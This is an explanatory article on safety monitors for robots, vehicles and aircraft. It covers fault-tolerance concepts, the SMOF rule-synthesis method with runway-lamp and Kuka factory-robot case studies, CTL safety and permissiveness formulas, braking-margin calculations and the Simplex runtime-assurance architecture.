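# Safety Monitors for Automatic and Autonomous Systems

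## What a safety monitor is and how it belongs to fault tolerance

A safety monitor is a component whose only job is to watch a machine while it runs and intervene when there is a threat of harm. The software it supervises, called the main controller, can be a simple control loop or a whole planning system. In a delivery robot, for example, the main controller finds routes, steers and picks up crates, while the monitor reads a few sensors and cuts the motor power if the robot goes too fast. Engineers use safety monitors in railway signalling, aircraft, industrial robots and self-driving cars, largely because the main controllers in these machines are too complicated for anyone to show that they contain no mistakes.

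The idea of a safety monitor and most of its vocabulary come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system.

### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the later work on safety monitors builds on the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The service a system delivers is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is what investigators judge or suppose to be the cause of an error, since they can nearly always trace causes a step further back.

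Suppose a warehouse robot should drive at 1 metre per second. Two sensors, one on each wheel, measure its speed, and the control program averages their readings. When a sensor sends nothing, the program wrongly records a zero. This mistake in the code is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years until a sensor cable works loose. The program then averages a true reading with a zero and stores half the real speed, which is an error. The controller adds power until the stored speed reaches 1 metre per second, by which time the robot is moving at 2. The service fails as soon as the robot drives faster than it should.

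The loose cable shows how the chain repeats from one component to the next. The sensor's silence is a failure of the sensor and an external fault for the program that depends on it. That fault can do damage only because the program already contains a weakness, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability.

Many errors never cause a failure. A program may overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it, or spare equipment may compensate for the error. Even when an error does lead to a failure, there is usually some delay, in this case the second or two the robot needs to speed up, and a run-time mechanism has to act during that delay.

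Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is meant to do rather than by its written specification. A robot that follows its specification exactly can still fail if the specification left something out. A monitor's rules are also a specification, so they can have the same kind of gap.

### Four ways to deal with faults

Avižienis and colleagues sort the means of making a system dependable into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system. For example, a programming language that forced the programmer to treat a missing reading as missing might have prevented the robot's bug. Fault removal finds and corrects faults already in the system, for instance through a test with one sensor unplugged. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often new ones will occur and what they would lead to. Fault tolerance aims to avoid service failures even when faults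 are present.

Fault prevention, removal and forecasting are mostly done before the machine enters service. Removal continues afterwards as maintenance, but maintenance needs an outside agent, such as a repair technician. A fault-tolerant system handles faults itself while it operates, which is what "online" means in online fault tolerance.

Fault tolerance is needed because the other three means always leave some faults. *Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes*, a paper on robots with several functions, gives two reasons for fitting monitors: some design faults survive development, and physical faults and faults in the interaction with people will occur during operation whatever the developers do. For autonomous systems that work close to humans, *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* emphasizes complexity, which makes fault-free software hardly attainable.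 Machine learning adds another difficulty. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a neural network learns its task from examples, so there is no well-defined specification to check it against, and the offline means often fall short.

Fault tolerance has two steps, detection and recovery. Detection turns an error into a signal. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) lists the common detection techniques. Two independent units can do the same calculation and compare results. A watchdog timer can raise a signal when a component has not responded in time. A reasonableness check tests whether a value lies within possible or permitted bounds. For example, the designers of RoboX, an autonomous mobile robot, used the robot's maximum speed as one bound.

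Recovery then brings the system into a state without the detected error. It takes three forms:

- Rollback returns the system to a state that it saved before the error appeared.
- Rollforward moves it to a new state from which it can continue, perhaps with reduced functions.
- Compensation uses redundant information or equipment to work out the correct state in spite of the error.

After that, the system may also deal with the fault itself by diagnosing it, isolating the faulty part and reconfiguring what remains. Rollback is popular in computing but has limited use for machines that move. Lussier and colleagues note that it is poorly suited to hard real-time deadlines. Also, restoring a robot's memory to an earlier state does not return the robot to its earlier position.

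### Keeping the service going, or only preventing harm

Voting is a classic way to keep a service correct. Three computers calculate the same command and the machine follows the majority, so a single wrong result has no effect. Identical copies help against hardware that breaks in one copy at a time, but if all three computers run the warehouse robot's program, each substitutes zero for the missing reading and they agree on the wrong speed. Avižienis and colleagues hold that the copies need separate designs to protect against a bug like this, which produces the same wrong result whenever the same situation arises. If three teams write the program independently and two of them handle the missing reading properly, the majority is right and the robot continues at 1 metre per second without the warehouse staff noticing anything.

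A safety monitor would handle the same loose cable differently. It measures the speed with its own sensor and applies one rule, which is to cut the motors and apply the brakes if the speed exceeds 1.3 metres per second. The robot still accelerates past that limit, but the monitor stops it in the aisle. The crate arrives late and the bug is still in the program, but the robot has not run into anyone at double its proper speed.

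Safety monitors fit within fault tolerance once failures are graded by severity, even though fault tolerance means avoiding service failures and a robot stuck in an aisle is delivering no service. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison with the benefit. A system whose failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent, is fail-safe. The monitor replaces a catastrophic failure with a minor one, which moves the robot towards being fail-safe but does not make its deliveries more reliable. Lussier and colleagues similarly divide techniques for tolerating design faults into those that maintain continuity of service, such as redundant designs, and those that limit what a failed task can do to the rest of the system or its surroundings. Safety monitors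 belong to the second group.

In this vocabulary, safety means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and availability means readiness to deliver correct service. Avižienis and colleagues name the two as an example of attributes that conflict, and they do so in a monitor because each unnecessary stop reduces availability. A monitor that never let the robot move would satisfy its speed rule, but the robot would do no work. A warehouse robot can usually stop without danger, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, so an aeroplane's monitor has to do something other than switch off the engines.

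Because a monitor has a narrow aim, it does not need to identify the cause of a fault. The rule about 1.3 metres per second does not refer to cables or averages, so it applies equally when a motor driver jams, an operator types in the wrong target, or a software update introduces an unforeseen bug. The monitor only has to detect that a speed is too high, whereas voting among redundant programs has to produce the right command, which is as hard as the original task.

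Safety monitors come from fault tolerance, but the dangers they guard against need not start with a fault. Lussier and colleagues use "fault tolerance" for coping with problems in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre or a software fault, and "robustness" for coping with an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of light. They concede that the two are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Masson's doctoral thesis, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), describes an accident in July 2016 in which a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre failed to detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground, drove into him and slightly injured him. This could be described as a fault in the robot's perception or as a situation its designers had not foreseen, but the harm to the child is the same either way. *SMOF*, which presents a framework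 for generating safety rules, describes active monitors as a means of keeping a system safe despite faults or adverse situations.

### One idea under many names

Researchers in different fields have separately developed, or at least named, this component. Ferreira and colleagues found it described in the literature as a safety kernel, safety manager, autonomous safety system, checker, guardian agent, safety bag and emergency layer. Some of these names refer to a particular design. A safety bag, a term that goes back to a railway signalling system, intercepts the actions that other components request and rejects those that would break its safety rules. The safety kernel in one project that Masson describes runs on a dedicated hardware board and can increase the safety distances when a distance sensor becomes unreliable. Control and aerospace engineers use the term runtime assurance when a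 verified mechanism checks the commands of an unverified controller and replaces them if necessary. The unverified controller may be advanced software or a human pilot.

Safety monitors all run the same loop, whatever they are called, and in a fast machine it runs many times a second. The monitor observes some part of the system or its surroundings, compares the observation with a rule, and intervenes if the rule requires it. Masson notes that for robots the rules are mostly if-then-else conditions, such as braking if the platform goes too fast. Each rule is based on a safety invariant, a condition on observable variables that must always hold. The observation may be a raw sensor value or the result of a longer calculation, such as a prediction of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Longer calculations can reveal danger earlier, but they also bring back some of the complexity that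 made the main controller hard to trust.

Monitors can be passive or active. A passive monitor reports that a rule no longer holds and leaves the response to someone or something else. Many monitors of this type come from runtime verification, a field of software research that checks running programs against formally stated properties. Masson describes one that followed an autonomous research vehicle only by reading the messages on its communication buses. Engineers can add such a monitor without changing the vehicle's code, which matters because changes could upset its timing or invalidate an earlier certification. An active monitor changes what the machine does by braking, blocking a command or handing control to a simpler controller. Only an active monitor is a safety monitor in the full sense, because an alarm alone leaves the robot moving and relies on a person who is present, attentive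 and quick enough to respond.

Whether a monitor is passive or active also affects the consequences of its mistakes. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a detection mechanism can fail in two ways, by signalling a loss that has not occurred or by not signalling one that has. A false alarm from a passive monitor distracts the operator and may eventually make them less willing to believe alarms, whereas one from an active monitor stops a working machine.

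### Automatic controllers and deliberative systems

How difficult the monitor's task is depends a great deal on the main controller. An automatic controller computes commands for a fixed task by a specified law. The warehouse robot's speed controller is one. In its simplest form the law would read

u = k · (v_target − v_measured)

where u is the change in motor power, v_target and v_measured are the wanted and the measured speed, and k is a constant that an engineer chose in advance. The same inputs always give the same command. The engineer can usually also write down, as a model of the machine's dynamics, how the robot will respond to it.

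A deliberative autonomous system chooses its own plans and actions to reach goals in an environment that its designers do not fully know in advance. Lussier and colleagues found everyday definitions of autonomy, such as the ability to manage oneself, unsuited to the systems they had in mind, so they defined it by function. In their definition, an autonomous system selects and carries out actions using one or more of planning, control of the plan's execution, situation recognition, and diagnosis. It may also learn. Planning means choosing and ordering actions according to their estimated results. They contrast these deliberative methods with the reactive mechanisms of classical automation, such as the speed controller.

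An autonomous robot normally contains automatic controllers as well, and the two are usually combined in a three-layer architecture. The decisional layer, at the top, uses an abstract model of the robot and its surroundings to compute plans. If it is told to bring two crates to the loading dock before noon, it decides which to fetch first and by which route. It isn't guaranteed to produce an answer within a fixed time. The executive layer turns each step of the plan into a sequence of tasks, so that "fetch the first crate" becomes driving to the shelf, aligning with it and lifting. If a task fails, the executive layer tries alternatives, and if none works, it passes the problem up to the decisional layer. The functional layer, which contains the speed controller with the bug, reads the sensors, computes trajectories and drives the motors under strict time limits. Its components can exchange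 data, but none of them has a view of the whole robot.

NASA used an architecture of this type on its Deep Space One probe in 1999, and in 2004 Lussier and colleagues found it the most common choice for complex autonomous systems. Designers vary it freely, and Lussier's laboratory, LAAS in Toulouse, developed a version for its robots that combines the planner and the executive in one layer. A separate component between that layer and the functional modules checks every request against a set of conditions and rejects those that break them.

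That component is a monitor, and designers have put monitors at the other levels too. Monitors in the functional layer, as Masson describes, mostly catch defective sensors and late responses, while those in the decisional layer check whether a plan respects safety constraints. A monitor can also stand outside all three layers, with its own means of observing the robot and acting on it. Such a monitor usually has fewer sensors and fewer ways to intervene than one inside the control software, but errors in that software are less likely to spread to it, and it can still stop the robot after the protections in the layers have failed.

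## Turning hazards into rules a monitor can enforce

An independent monitor needs rules before it can act. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes the usual way of writing them as ad hoc and adds that existing monitors have had very few interventions to choose from, often just an irreversible power cut. To address these problems, the laboratory developed the Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF), a method with a supporting software tool. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and restate the hazards as safety invariants. They model each invariant together with what the monitor can observe and do, and the tool searches the model for rules that work. Finally, the engineers check the rules for conflicts and program them into the monitor.

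Masson applied the whole process to a robot that measures the lamps along airport runways, and revisited an earlier application to a factory robot. The two cases show which parts of the work a computer can do and which still depend on an engineer's judgement.

### From hazards to invariants

The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends measuring the brightness of runway lamps every month, and an airfield cannot allow traffic if the lamps do not meet the requirements. People now do this work between about 1 and 4 in the morning, staring at bright lights in the dark. The French company Sterela was developing a four-wheeled robot to replace these workers, with a light sensor held out to one side. The sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator follows the mission on a tablet from the end of the runway but cannot see the robot.

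The team used HAZOP-UML to find the hazards. In HAZOP, analysts combine each element of a system with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" or "other than", and ask what would follow. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapted the technique to UML, a standard notation for drawing software designs. In HAZOP-UML, the elements are the steps of a planned mission, such as the messages between operator and robot.

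One of the runway robot's messages is "load map". Combined with "other than", it means the operator loads the wrong map. The robot would then plan its route from false information and might drive through a prohibited zone. The analysts rated this highly severe and recommended marking the zones physically, so that the robot can detect them whichever map is loaded, and monitoring its distance from them. "Follow line" combined with "no" means the robot fails to drive parallel to the row of lamps and may hit one.

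The mission model had 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 deviations. The analysts could give 226 of them a concrete interpretation, and 97 of those had a severity above zero. Many led to the same few outcomes, so the final list had 10 hazards. A monitor could address four of them:

- The robot moves at a dangerous speed.
- Nobody can clear the robot off the runway in an emergency.
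- The robot enters an unauthorised zone.
- The robot collides with an obstacle.

The monitor could not treat the other six, because a monitor can treat a hazard only if it can detect the danger coming and prevent it. One was that the runway might be open to aircraft during the mission. Braking the robot cannot close the runway to aircraft, so the control tower has to validate each mission beforehand. Operating rules also had to cover an insufficient battery charge, wrongly checked lamps, an unavailable operator and a fall while people load or unload the robot. The sixth hazard, debris dropped on the runway, had to be handled through the robot's mechanical structure.

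Some hazards become invariants almost word for word. For example, the monitor can check "The robot must not enter a prohibited zone" just by computing a distance. The emergency hazard took more thought. Sterela first wanted the robot to drive itself off the runway when a plane had to land, but Masson explains that this would have meant certifying the navigation, battery, sensors and motors together. The battery alone ruled this out, because the robot cannot measure its charge precisely and might run flat on the way. The team decided that the operator would fetch the robot instead, which requires knowing where it is. They assumed that any position the robot transmits is correct, so the only remaining danger was a broken radio link. The invariant became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational", and the resulting rule stops the robot as soon as the link fails.

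This invariant looks quite different from the hazard it came from, and other versions were possible. LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela* lists a looser one, in which the robot must not travel a long distance without communication. Masson says that no method exists for this step and that it relies on the user's expertise. The later mathematical guarantees apply to the invariant, so they are of little use if the engineers derived the wrong invariant or if the hazard analysis missed something. Hazard analyses of this type are systematic but not exhaustive, and HAZOP-UML covers only hazards of operation, so other methods must cover sharp edges and electric shocks.

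### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

The speed invariant of the runway robot is the simplest one to model. It requires v < v_max, where v is the robot's speed and v_max the limit. The model does not need the exact speed, only which of three classes it falls into:

- Below v_max − margin, the state is safe.
- From v_max − margin up to v_max, it is a warning state.
- At v_max or above, it is catastrophic.

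Engineers derive the margin from the worst-case reaction time of the monitor and response time of the machine. In general, a warning state is any non-catastrophic state that could lead to a catastrophic one in a single step, so every route to catastrophe passes through a warning state. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) traces this division into safe, warning and catastrophic states to work by Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues in 2012, which refined an earlier risk model by Guiochet's group. SMOF treats catastrophic states as irreversible. Its invariants concern the values of variables at a given moment, so they don't cover rules about the order of events.

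The model must also describe how the system moves between states without a monitor. SMOF initially allows every transition, and the engineer deletes only those that are physically impossible. For example, speed cannot go from the safe class to the catastrophic class without passing through the margin. The model does not include the main controller, so the analysis covers any command that is physically possible.

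This makes the method suitable for a deliberative system, whose plans nobody can list in advance, and a new planner does not invalidate the rules. But the monitor also guards against movements that the planner would never order. With an automatic controller, engineers could add the control law to the model and might need fewer restrictions, but the rules would then depend on the controller working as specified, and a monitor is not supposed to depend on that.

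The model represents an intervention by its effect and its preconditions. The effect is to remove some of the possible transitions. Braking, for example, removes those in which the speed rises to the next class. Engineers can count on the effect when the preconditions hold. A static precondition concerns the present state. For example, a device that keeps an arm folded is useful only if the arm is already folded. A sequential precondition concerns the state just before. Braking has one because a heavy platform takes time to respond. If the monitor brakes just as the speed enters the margin, the whole margin is available for that response. If the speed has been in the margin for some time, it may be just below the limit, and braking would come too late.

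A safety rule pairs a warning state with one or more interventions, and a strategy is the full set of rules for one invariant. The speed invariant has one warning state and one intervention, so the tool returns the obvious strategy of braking whenever the speed is within the margin.

### Safety and permissiveness as formulas

A strategy has to keep the system out of catastrophic states and still leave it able to work. SMOF expresses both requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), a notation for statements about a system's possible futures. The futures branch like a tree from any state, because the system could do different things next. In CTL, A means "on every branch", E means "on at least one branch", G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment".

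The safety property is

AG(¬cata)

where ¬ means "not" and cata is true in the catastrophic states. In words, whatever the system does, it is never in a catastrophic state. A monitor that holds the brakes on for ever satisfies this formula.

Permissiveness excludes that monitor. For every non-catastrophic state s, SMOF by default requires

AG(EF s)

which means that wherever the system has got to, some future still leads to s. The monitor may close off some routes between two states but not all of them. A weaker form, called simple permissiveness, is

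EF s

which requires only that the system can reach s from its initial state. The weaker formula allows interventions that the system cannot undo.

The prohibited-zone invariant shows the difference between requiring AG(EF s) and requiring only EF s. The robot can be far from the zone, close to it or inside it, and the monitor's only intervention is a full stop. The natural rule, stopping the robot when it gets close, leaves it stuck there because the monitor keeps it stationary for as long as it is close. The robot can't get far away again, so AG(EF s) fails, and SMOF reported that no solution existed. When Masson asked only for EF s, the tool found this rule, since a robot starting far from the zone can reach every non-catastrophic state at least once. In practice, somebody has to go out, move the stopped robot and restart it.

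Requiring access to every harmless state is a substitute for knowing what the robot will need to do. The designers of SMOF reasoned that a versatile autonomous system operates in many different states, so a monitor that keeps them all reachable cannot block its work. For an automatic controller with one fixed task, an engineer could name the few states that the task requires. LAAS-CNRS concedes that the generic requirement is "very demanding" and often the reason a search for strategies finds none. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* describes a remedy in which the engineer specifies the robot's essential tasks and the tool protects only the states those tasks need, which allows more strategies to qualify.

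Permissiveness is also a limited guarantee, because AG(EF s) ensures that a route to s exists but not that the route is short or that the main controller will take it. It does rule out traps, which recent work on a related problem shows are easy to create by accident. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) automatically generated robot supervisors from logical specifications. These supervisors are part of the main control software and choose the next action whenever a function such as motion planning reports success or failure. Some satisfied their specification but could still enter cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Conner and colleagues therefore audit each supervisor after generating it and block the defective ones. SMOF rejects comparable traps during its search, because they violate AG(EF s).

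### Searching for a strategy

SMOF relies on NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that examines every state a finite model can reach and decides whether a formula holds. An engineer could write rules by hand and check them with NuSMV, but LAAS-CNRS warns that this may be tedious and error-prone, so SMOF also proposes the rules.

A strategy can assign any combination of interventions, including none, to each warning state. With k interventions and w warning states there are up to 2^(k·w) strategies, too many to test one at a time except in small models. SMOF builds the strategies as a tree and calls NuSMV as it goes. When a partial strategy fails one of the search criteria, the tool drops every strategy that extends it.

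The search has three variants. The first lists every satisfactory strategy. The second returns at least all the minimal strategies, in which removing any single intervention would break the invariant. If either of these finds nothing, the model has no solution. The third variant is fast but discards branches more aggressively, so it may find nothing even when a solution exists. The laboratory also treated the problem as a game between the monitor and an adversary, but dropped this version because of its performance. *Model-checking and Game Theory for the Synthesis of Safety Rules* compares the two approaches.

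SMOF does not rank the strategies it finds by cost or by lost production. By contrast, the method in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) verifies candidate safety controllers for robots that share a manufacturing task with people, then selects among them by a set of optimality criteria. In some circumstances, the chosen controller can also return the process from a safe state to its original task.

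### The factory robot's arm

The factory robot from the German company Kuka is a mobile platform with a jointed arm. It picks up and carries objects in a workspace it shares with people. The hazard analysis produced 13 invariants, and a monitor could handle seven of them. One invariant is that the arm must not be extended while the platform moves faster than a set limit.

The monitor observes the platform's speed, in three classes (low, within the margin, and high), and whether the arm extends beyond the platform. That gives six states. High speed with the arm extended is catastrophic. Three others are warning states. One of these is speed within the margin with the arm folded, because the robot could speed up and extend its arm in a single step.

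| Speed | Arm | Type of state | Strategy with brakes only | Strategy with brakes and arm block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Folded | Safe | No action | No action |
| Low | Extended | Safe | No action | No action |
| Within margin | Folded | Warning | Brake | Block arm |
| Within margin | Extended | Warning | Brake | Brake |
| High | Folded | Warning | Unreachable | Block arm |
| High | Extended | Catastrophic | Unreachable | Unreachable |

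Suppose first that the monitor can only brake. It must brake whenever the speed enters the margin, even with the arm folded, because it cannot keep the arm folded once the platform is going fast. This satisfies AG(¬cata), but the platform can then never go fast, even in the harmless state where its arm is folded, so permissiveness fails for that state. Relaxing the requirement to EF s does not help, because the robot cannot reach high speed even once. SMOF therefore returns no strategy.

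The solution Masson describes is to give the monitor a second intervention, which blocks the arm. Its static precondition is that the arm is folded, and it keeps the arm folded in the next step. The tool then finds exactly one strategy, which is to block the arm if it is folded and the speed is within the margin or higher, and to brake if the arm is extended and the speed is within the margin.

This strategy is safe because it removes the transition from each warning state to the catastrophic state. It also respects the sequential precondition on braking. The blocked arm cannot extend while the speed is in the margin, so the robot can enter the "within margin, extended" state only from low speed, when the whole margin is still available for braking. The strategy is permissive because the robot can drive fast with its arm folded, slow down, extend the arm, fold it and speed up again.

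The new intervention needs either an extra actuator or existing equipment and software made reliable enough for a safety function. Masson points out that the owners might do without it. If the robot can carry its boxes well enough at moderate speed, nobody needs the unreachable state, and braking alone would be acceptable. Because a plain "no solution" does not help an engineer see this, Masson built a diagnosis tool that lists the states a safe strategy makes unreachable and identifies the interventions responsible. She also worked out an algorithm for suggesting new interventions but had not implemented it.

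For another of the Kuka invariants, the search found no safe strategy at all. The robot carries open-topped boxes and must not tilt one so far that parts fall out. At first the monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not control the gripper, so the robot could still pick up a box with the gripper already tilted. One solution was to weaken the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area, because the industrial partner considered that parts falling inside that area would drop from a low height and do little harm. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which allowed SMOF to find a strategy for the original invariant.

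### When the robot has to work close to danger

The runway robot's collision invariant was much harder, because the robot's task takes it right up to objects it must not hit. Its two laser sensors, mounted low on the platform, could detect an obstacle but could not tell a lamp from a person. The light sensor passes over a lamp but would strike a person, so to be safe, the monitor would have had to keep the light sensor away from every obstacle, including the lamps. A third laser sensor, placed higher on the extension that carries the light sensor, solved this problem. If a low sensor detects something and the high one does not, the obstacle is low enough to pass underneath.

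There was still no permissive strategy when a full stop was the only intervention. A robot with a lamp beneath its extension is one step from hitting the lamp with its platform, so by definition it is in a warning state. In most applications a system has no reason to stay in a warning state, so the monitor pushes it out, but this robot has to drive in one for as long as it measures. After several iterations, Masson and Sterela's engineers settled on an intervention that prevents the robot from steering further right, towards the lamps. The monitor applies this intervention the whole time the robot is measuring, as part of normal operation.

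The first model of this problem treated the obstacle as a single point and had 16 warning states. SMOF solved it with a strategy that stops the robot for a high obstacle and restricts its steering for a low one. But real obstacles have width, and several can be present at once. A fuller model divided the robot and its surroundings into five zones and recorded what occupied each, which produced 94 warning states. With two interventions, the number of conceivable strategies rises from about 4 billion in the first model to about 4 × 10^56 in the fuller one.

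The search variant that returns all minimal strategies could not finish in a realistic time. The fast variant finished in 4 minutes but found no strategy, although one existed. Masson wrote it by hand, carrying over the idea from the small model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was both safe and permissive in the strong sense. Checking a proposed strategy is far easier than searching for one, so this is a workable fallback for models too large for the tool if an engineer can guess a strategy. Masson could do so here because the strategy consists of two short rules, but a problem with many interacting interventions might not have such a simple solution.

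The proof also depends on the assumptions the engineers wrote into the model, and the fuller model needed many of them. They had to state that obstacles do not appear from nowhere, that low obstacles do not turn into high ones, and that low obstacles never move. A small animal on the runway would break the last assumption. They calculated the stopping distance for pedestrians walking at about 5 kilometres per hour because an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot works. If someone ignores that rule, the monitor can follow its verified strategy exactly and still stop the robot too late.

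### Conflicts between rules

SMOF handles each invariant separately, which keeps the models small enough for people to check. But the monitor has to enforce all the strategies together, and rules that are sound individually can conflict. In Masson's example, one rule makes a self-driving car brake when it is too close to the car in front, and another makes it speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both conditions can hold at once.

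The method's last step is therefore to merge the models and check them again. Different models may divide the same quantity differently. For example, the runway robot's speed invariant uses three classes, while its collision invariant distinguishes only stopped from moving. The merged model has four classes (stopped, moving below the margin, within the margin, and at or above the limit), and each original class corresponds to one or more of these. When any rule triggers an intervention, the merged model applies the intervention's effect everywhere it matters.

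The model checker can detect a crude contradiction, such as one rule raising a variable while another lowers it. Other incompatibilities do not show up in such an abstract model, so engineers have to list the pairs of interventions that must never occur together. For each pair i and j, NuSMV checks

AG ¬(i ∧ j)

where ∧ means "and". In words, the monitor never applies both at the same time. The engineers also recheck permissiveness, because a rule made for one invariant may cut off states that another invariant's strategy had left open.

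The runway robot's four strategies passed these checks. Some interventions can safely be applied at the same time, and the collision strategy sometimes needs both of its interventions at once. If a person is in front of the robot and a lamp is beside it, the monitor has to stop the robot and restrict its steering, because the lamp may be closer than the braking distance.

Such checks matter more as the number of rules grows, but published tests often involve very few. *Safe-ROS* (2025) put a separate safety system on a nuclear inspection robot. Its evaluation covered only one requirement, that the robot stop when too close to an obstacle, so it could not reveal conflicts between rules. In SMOF, engineers must write down how the variables of different invariants depend on one another, and if they overlook a dependency, the model checker can miss a conflict. Gleirscher proposes an algebra of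 risk models that would let engineers specify dependencies between hazards, and suggests adding it to SMOF.

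## Monitoring an automatic controller: deciding when to step in

SMOF leaves the main controller out of its model. With an automatic controller, engineers usually know the control law and the machine's dynamics. A monitor can use this knowledge to detect that something has gone wrong and to calculate the last moment when stepping in will still help.

### Timers, ranges and predictions

The simplest check is a watchdog timer. An automatic controller issues commands at a fixed interval. If that interval is 50 milliseconds, for example, a monitor can treat 100 milliseconds without a command as a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar check for the monitor's own components, which send regular "heartbeat" signals while they are working.

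A range check, or reasonableness check, can take its limits from physics. If a vehicle's brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared, its speed can fall by no more than 0.25 metres per second (m/s) in a 50-millisecond cycle. If the speed reading drops from 10 m/s to 4 m/s between one cycle and the next, either the sensor is broken or the vehicle has hit something.

With a model of the dynamics, the monitor can also compare measured with predicted behaviour. Suppose the controller orders full braking at 10 m/s. After 0.2 seconds the model predicts a speed of 9 m/s, but the sensor reads 9.8. Engineers call the difference, here 0.8 m/s, the residual. If sensor noise and small model errors rarely produce a residual above 0.3, the monitor can treat 0.8 as a sign of a fault in the brakes, the sensor or the model. A threshold below 0.3 would catch faults sooner but raise more false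 alarms. Many control systems already compute the residual. For instance, the estimator in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) corrects its estimate of the machine's state at every sample by a multiple of the residual.

These checks need little computation, but they miss an important kind of failure. A program that sends the wrong command on time passes the watchdog. If the command is to accelerate towards a wall and the vehicle follows it exactly, the residual is zero, and the speed may stay within its permitted range until the impact. To catch this, the monitor has to work out where the vehicle is heading.

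### States that obey the rule and are already lost

A vehicle facing a wall must keep its distance from the wall above zero. The allowed set contains every state that obeys this rule at the current moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is allowed because it has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

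The safe set is therefore smaller than the allowed set. A set of allowed states is safe, for a given controller, if a system that starts inside it stays inside it for ever:

if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t

where x is the state and S the safe set. Mathematicians call this property forward invariance. It depends on the controller and on the hardware, so a car with worn brakes has a smaller safe set than the same car with new ones. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the given hardware is the viability kernel. Outside it, harm is inevitable whichever program is in charge.

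For a vehicle driving straight at a wall, the viability kernel has a simple formula. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at b needs v²/(2b) to stop, so it is safe only if its distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b)

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 9 metres from the wall, it obeys the rule but will still crash. SMOF's margins account for such states, and the engineer can calculate the required margin from a model of the dynamics.

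### Reaction time and the safety margin

The vehicle can stop within 10 metres only if the brakes work at once. Suppose 0.3 seconds can pass before they take hold, which includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the calculation and the brakes' response. At a steady 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 3 metres in that time, so it needs 3 + 10 = 13 metres to stop.

A faulty controller may not hold the speed steady, though. If it accelerates at a during a delay of τ, the distance needed is

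D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

With a = 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 3.09 metres during the delay and reaches 10.6 m/s. It then needs another 11.24 metres to stop, for a total of about 14.3 metres. Nearly all of the increase comes from the higher speed at which braking starts, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The same formula gives about 0.65 metres at 1 m/s and 48.5 metres at 20 m/s. A fixed margin of 14.3 metres would keep a slow vehicle needlessly far from the wall and let a fast one crash into it, so a good monitor recalculates the margin as speed changes.

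The margin also determines how quickly the system must handle a fault. Suppose the controller starts accelerating at 2 m/s² when the vehicle is 20 metres from the wall. Without braking, the vehicle hits the wall after 1.7 seconds, but the brakes must take hold within 0.67 seconds to stop it in time. The 0.3-second delay leaves 0.37 seconds to notice the danger, so a watchdog that waits half a second would be too slow. A monitor that tests the distance directly avoids this problem because it orders the brakes when the distance falls to D, whatever the cause.

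### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a form of runtime assurance based on this kind of test. It combines an unverified main controller with a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify. A decision module observes the machine and switches control to the fallback when necessary. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the reasoning behind the architecture in a 2001 article.

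Sha illustrates the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs for sorting a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but verified. A protective layer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A timer limits how long it may run, and a quick check tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct.

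A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering or throttle command is the right one. Sha therefore has the decision module check a command's consequences instead of its correctness. The module rejects a command only if the command might take the machine beyond the states the fallback can stabilise. A bad command can pass this test, so Simplex guarantees only that the fallback can still take over afterwards, not that the machine will perform well.

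The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software developed for the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. A person can also take the place of the main controller. In one of Sha's examples, that person is a hospital patient who presses a button for more painkiller. Similarly, the F-16's system for avoiding collisions with the ground supervises a pilot. Other researchers have extended Simplex to perception software.

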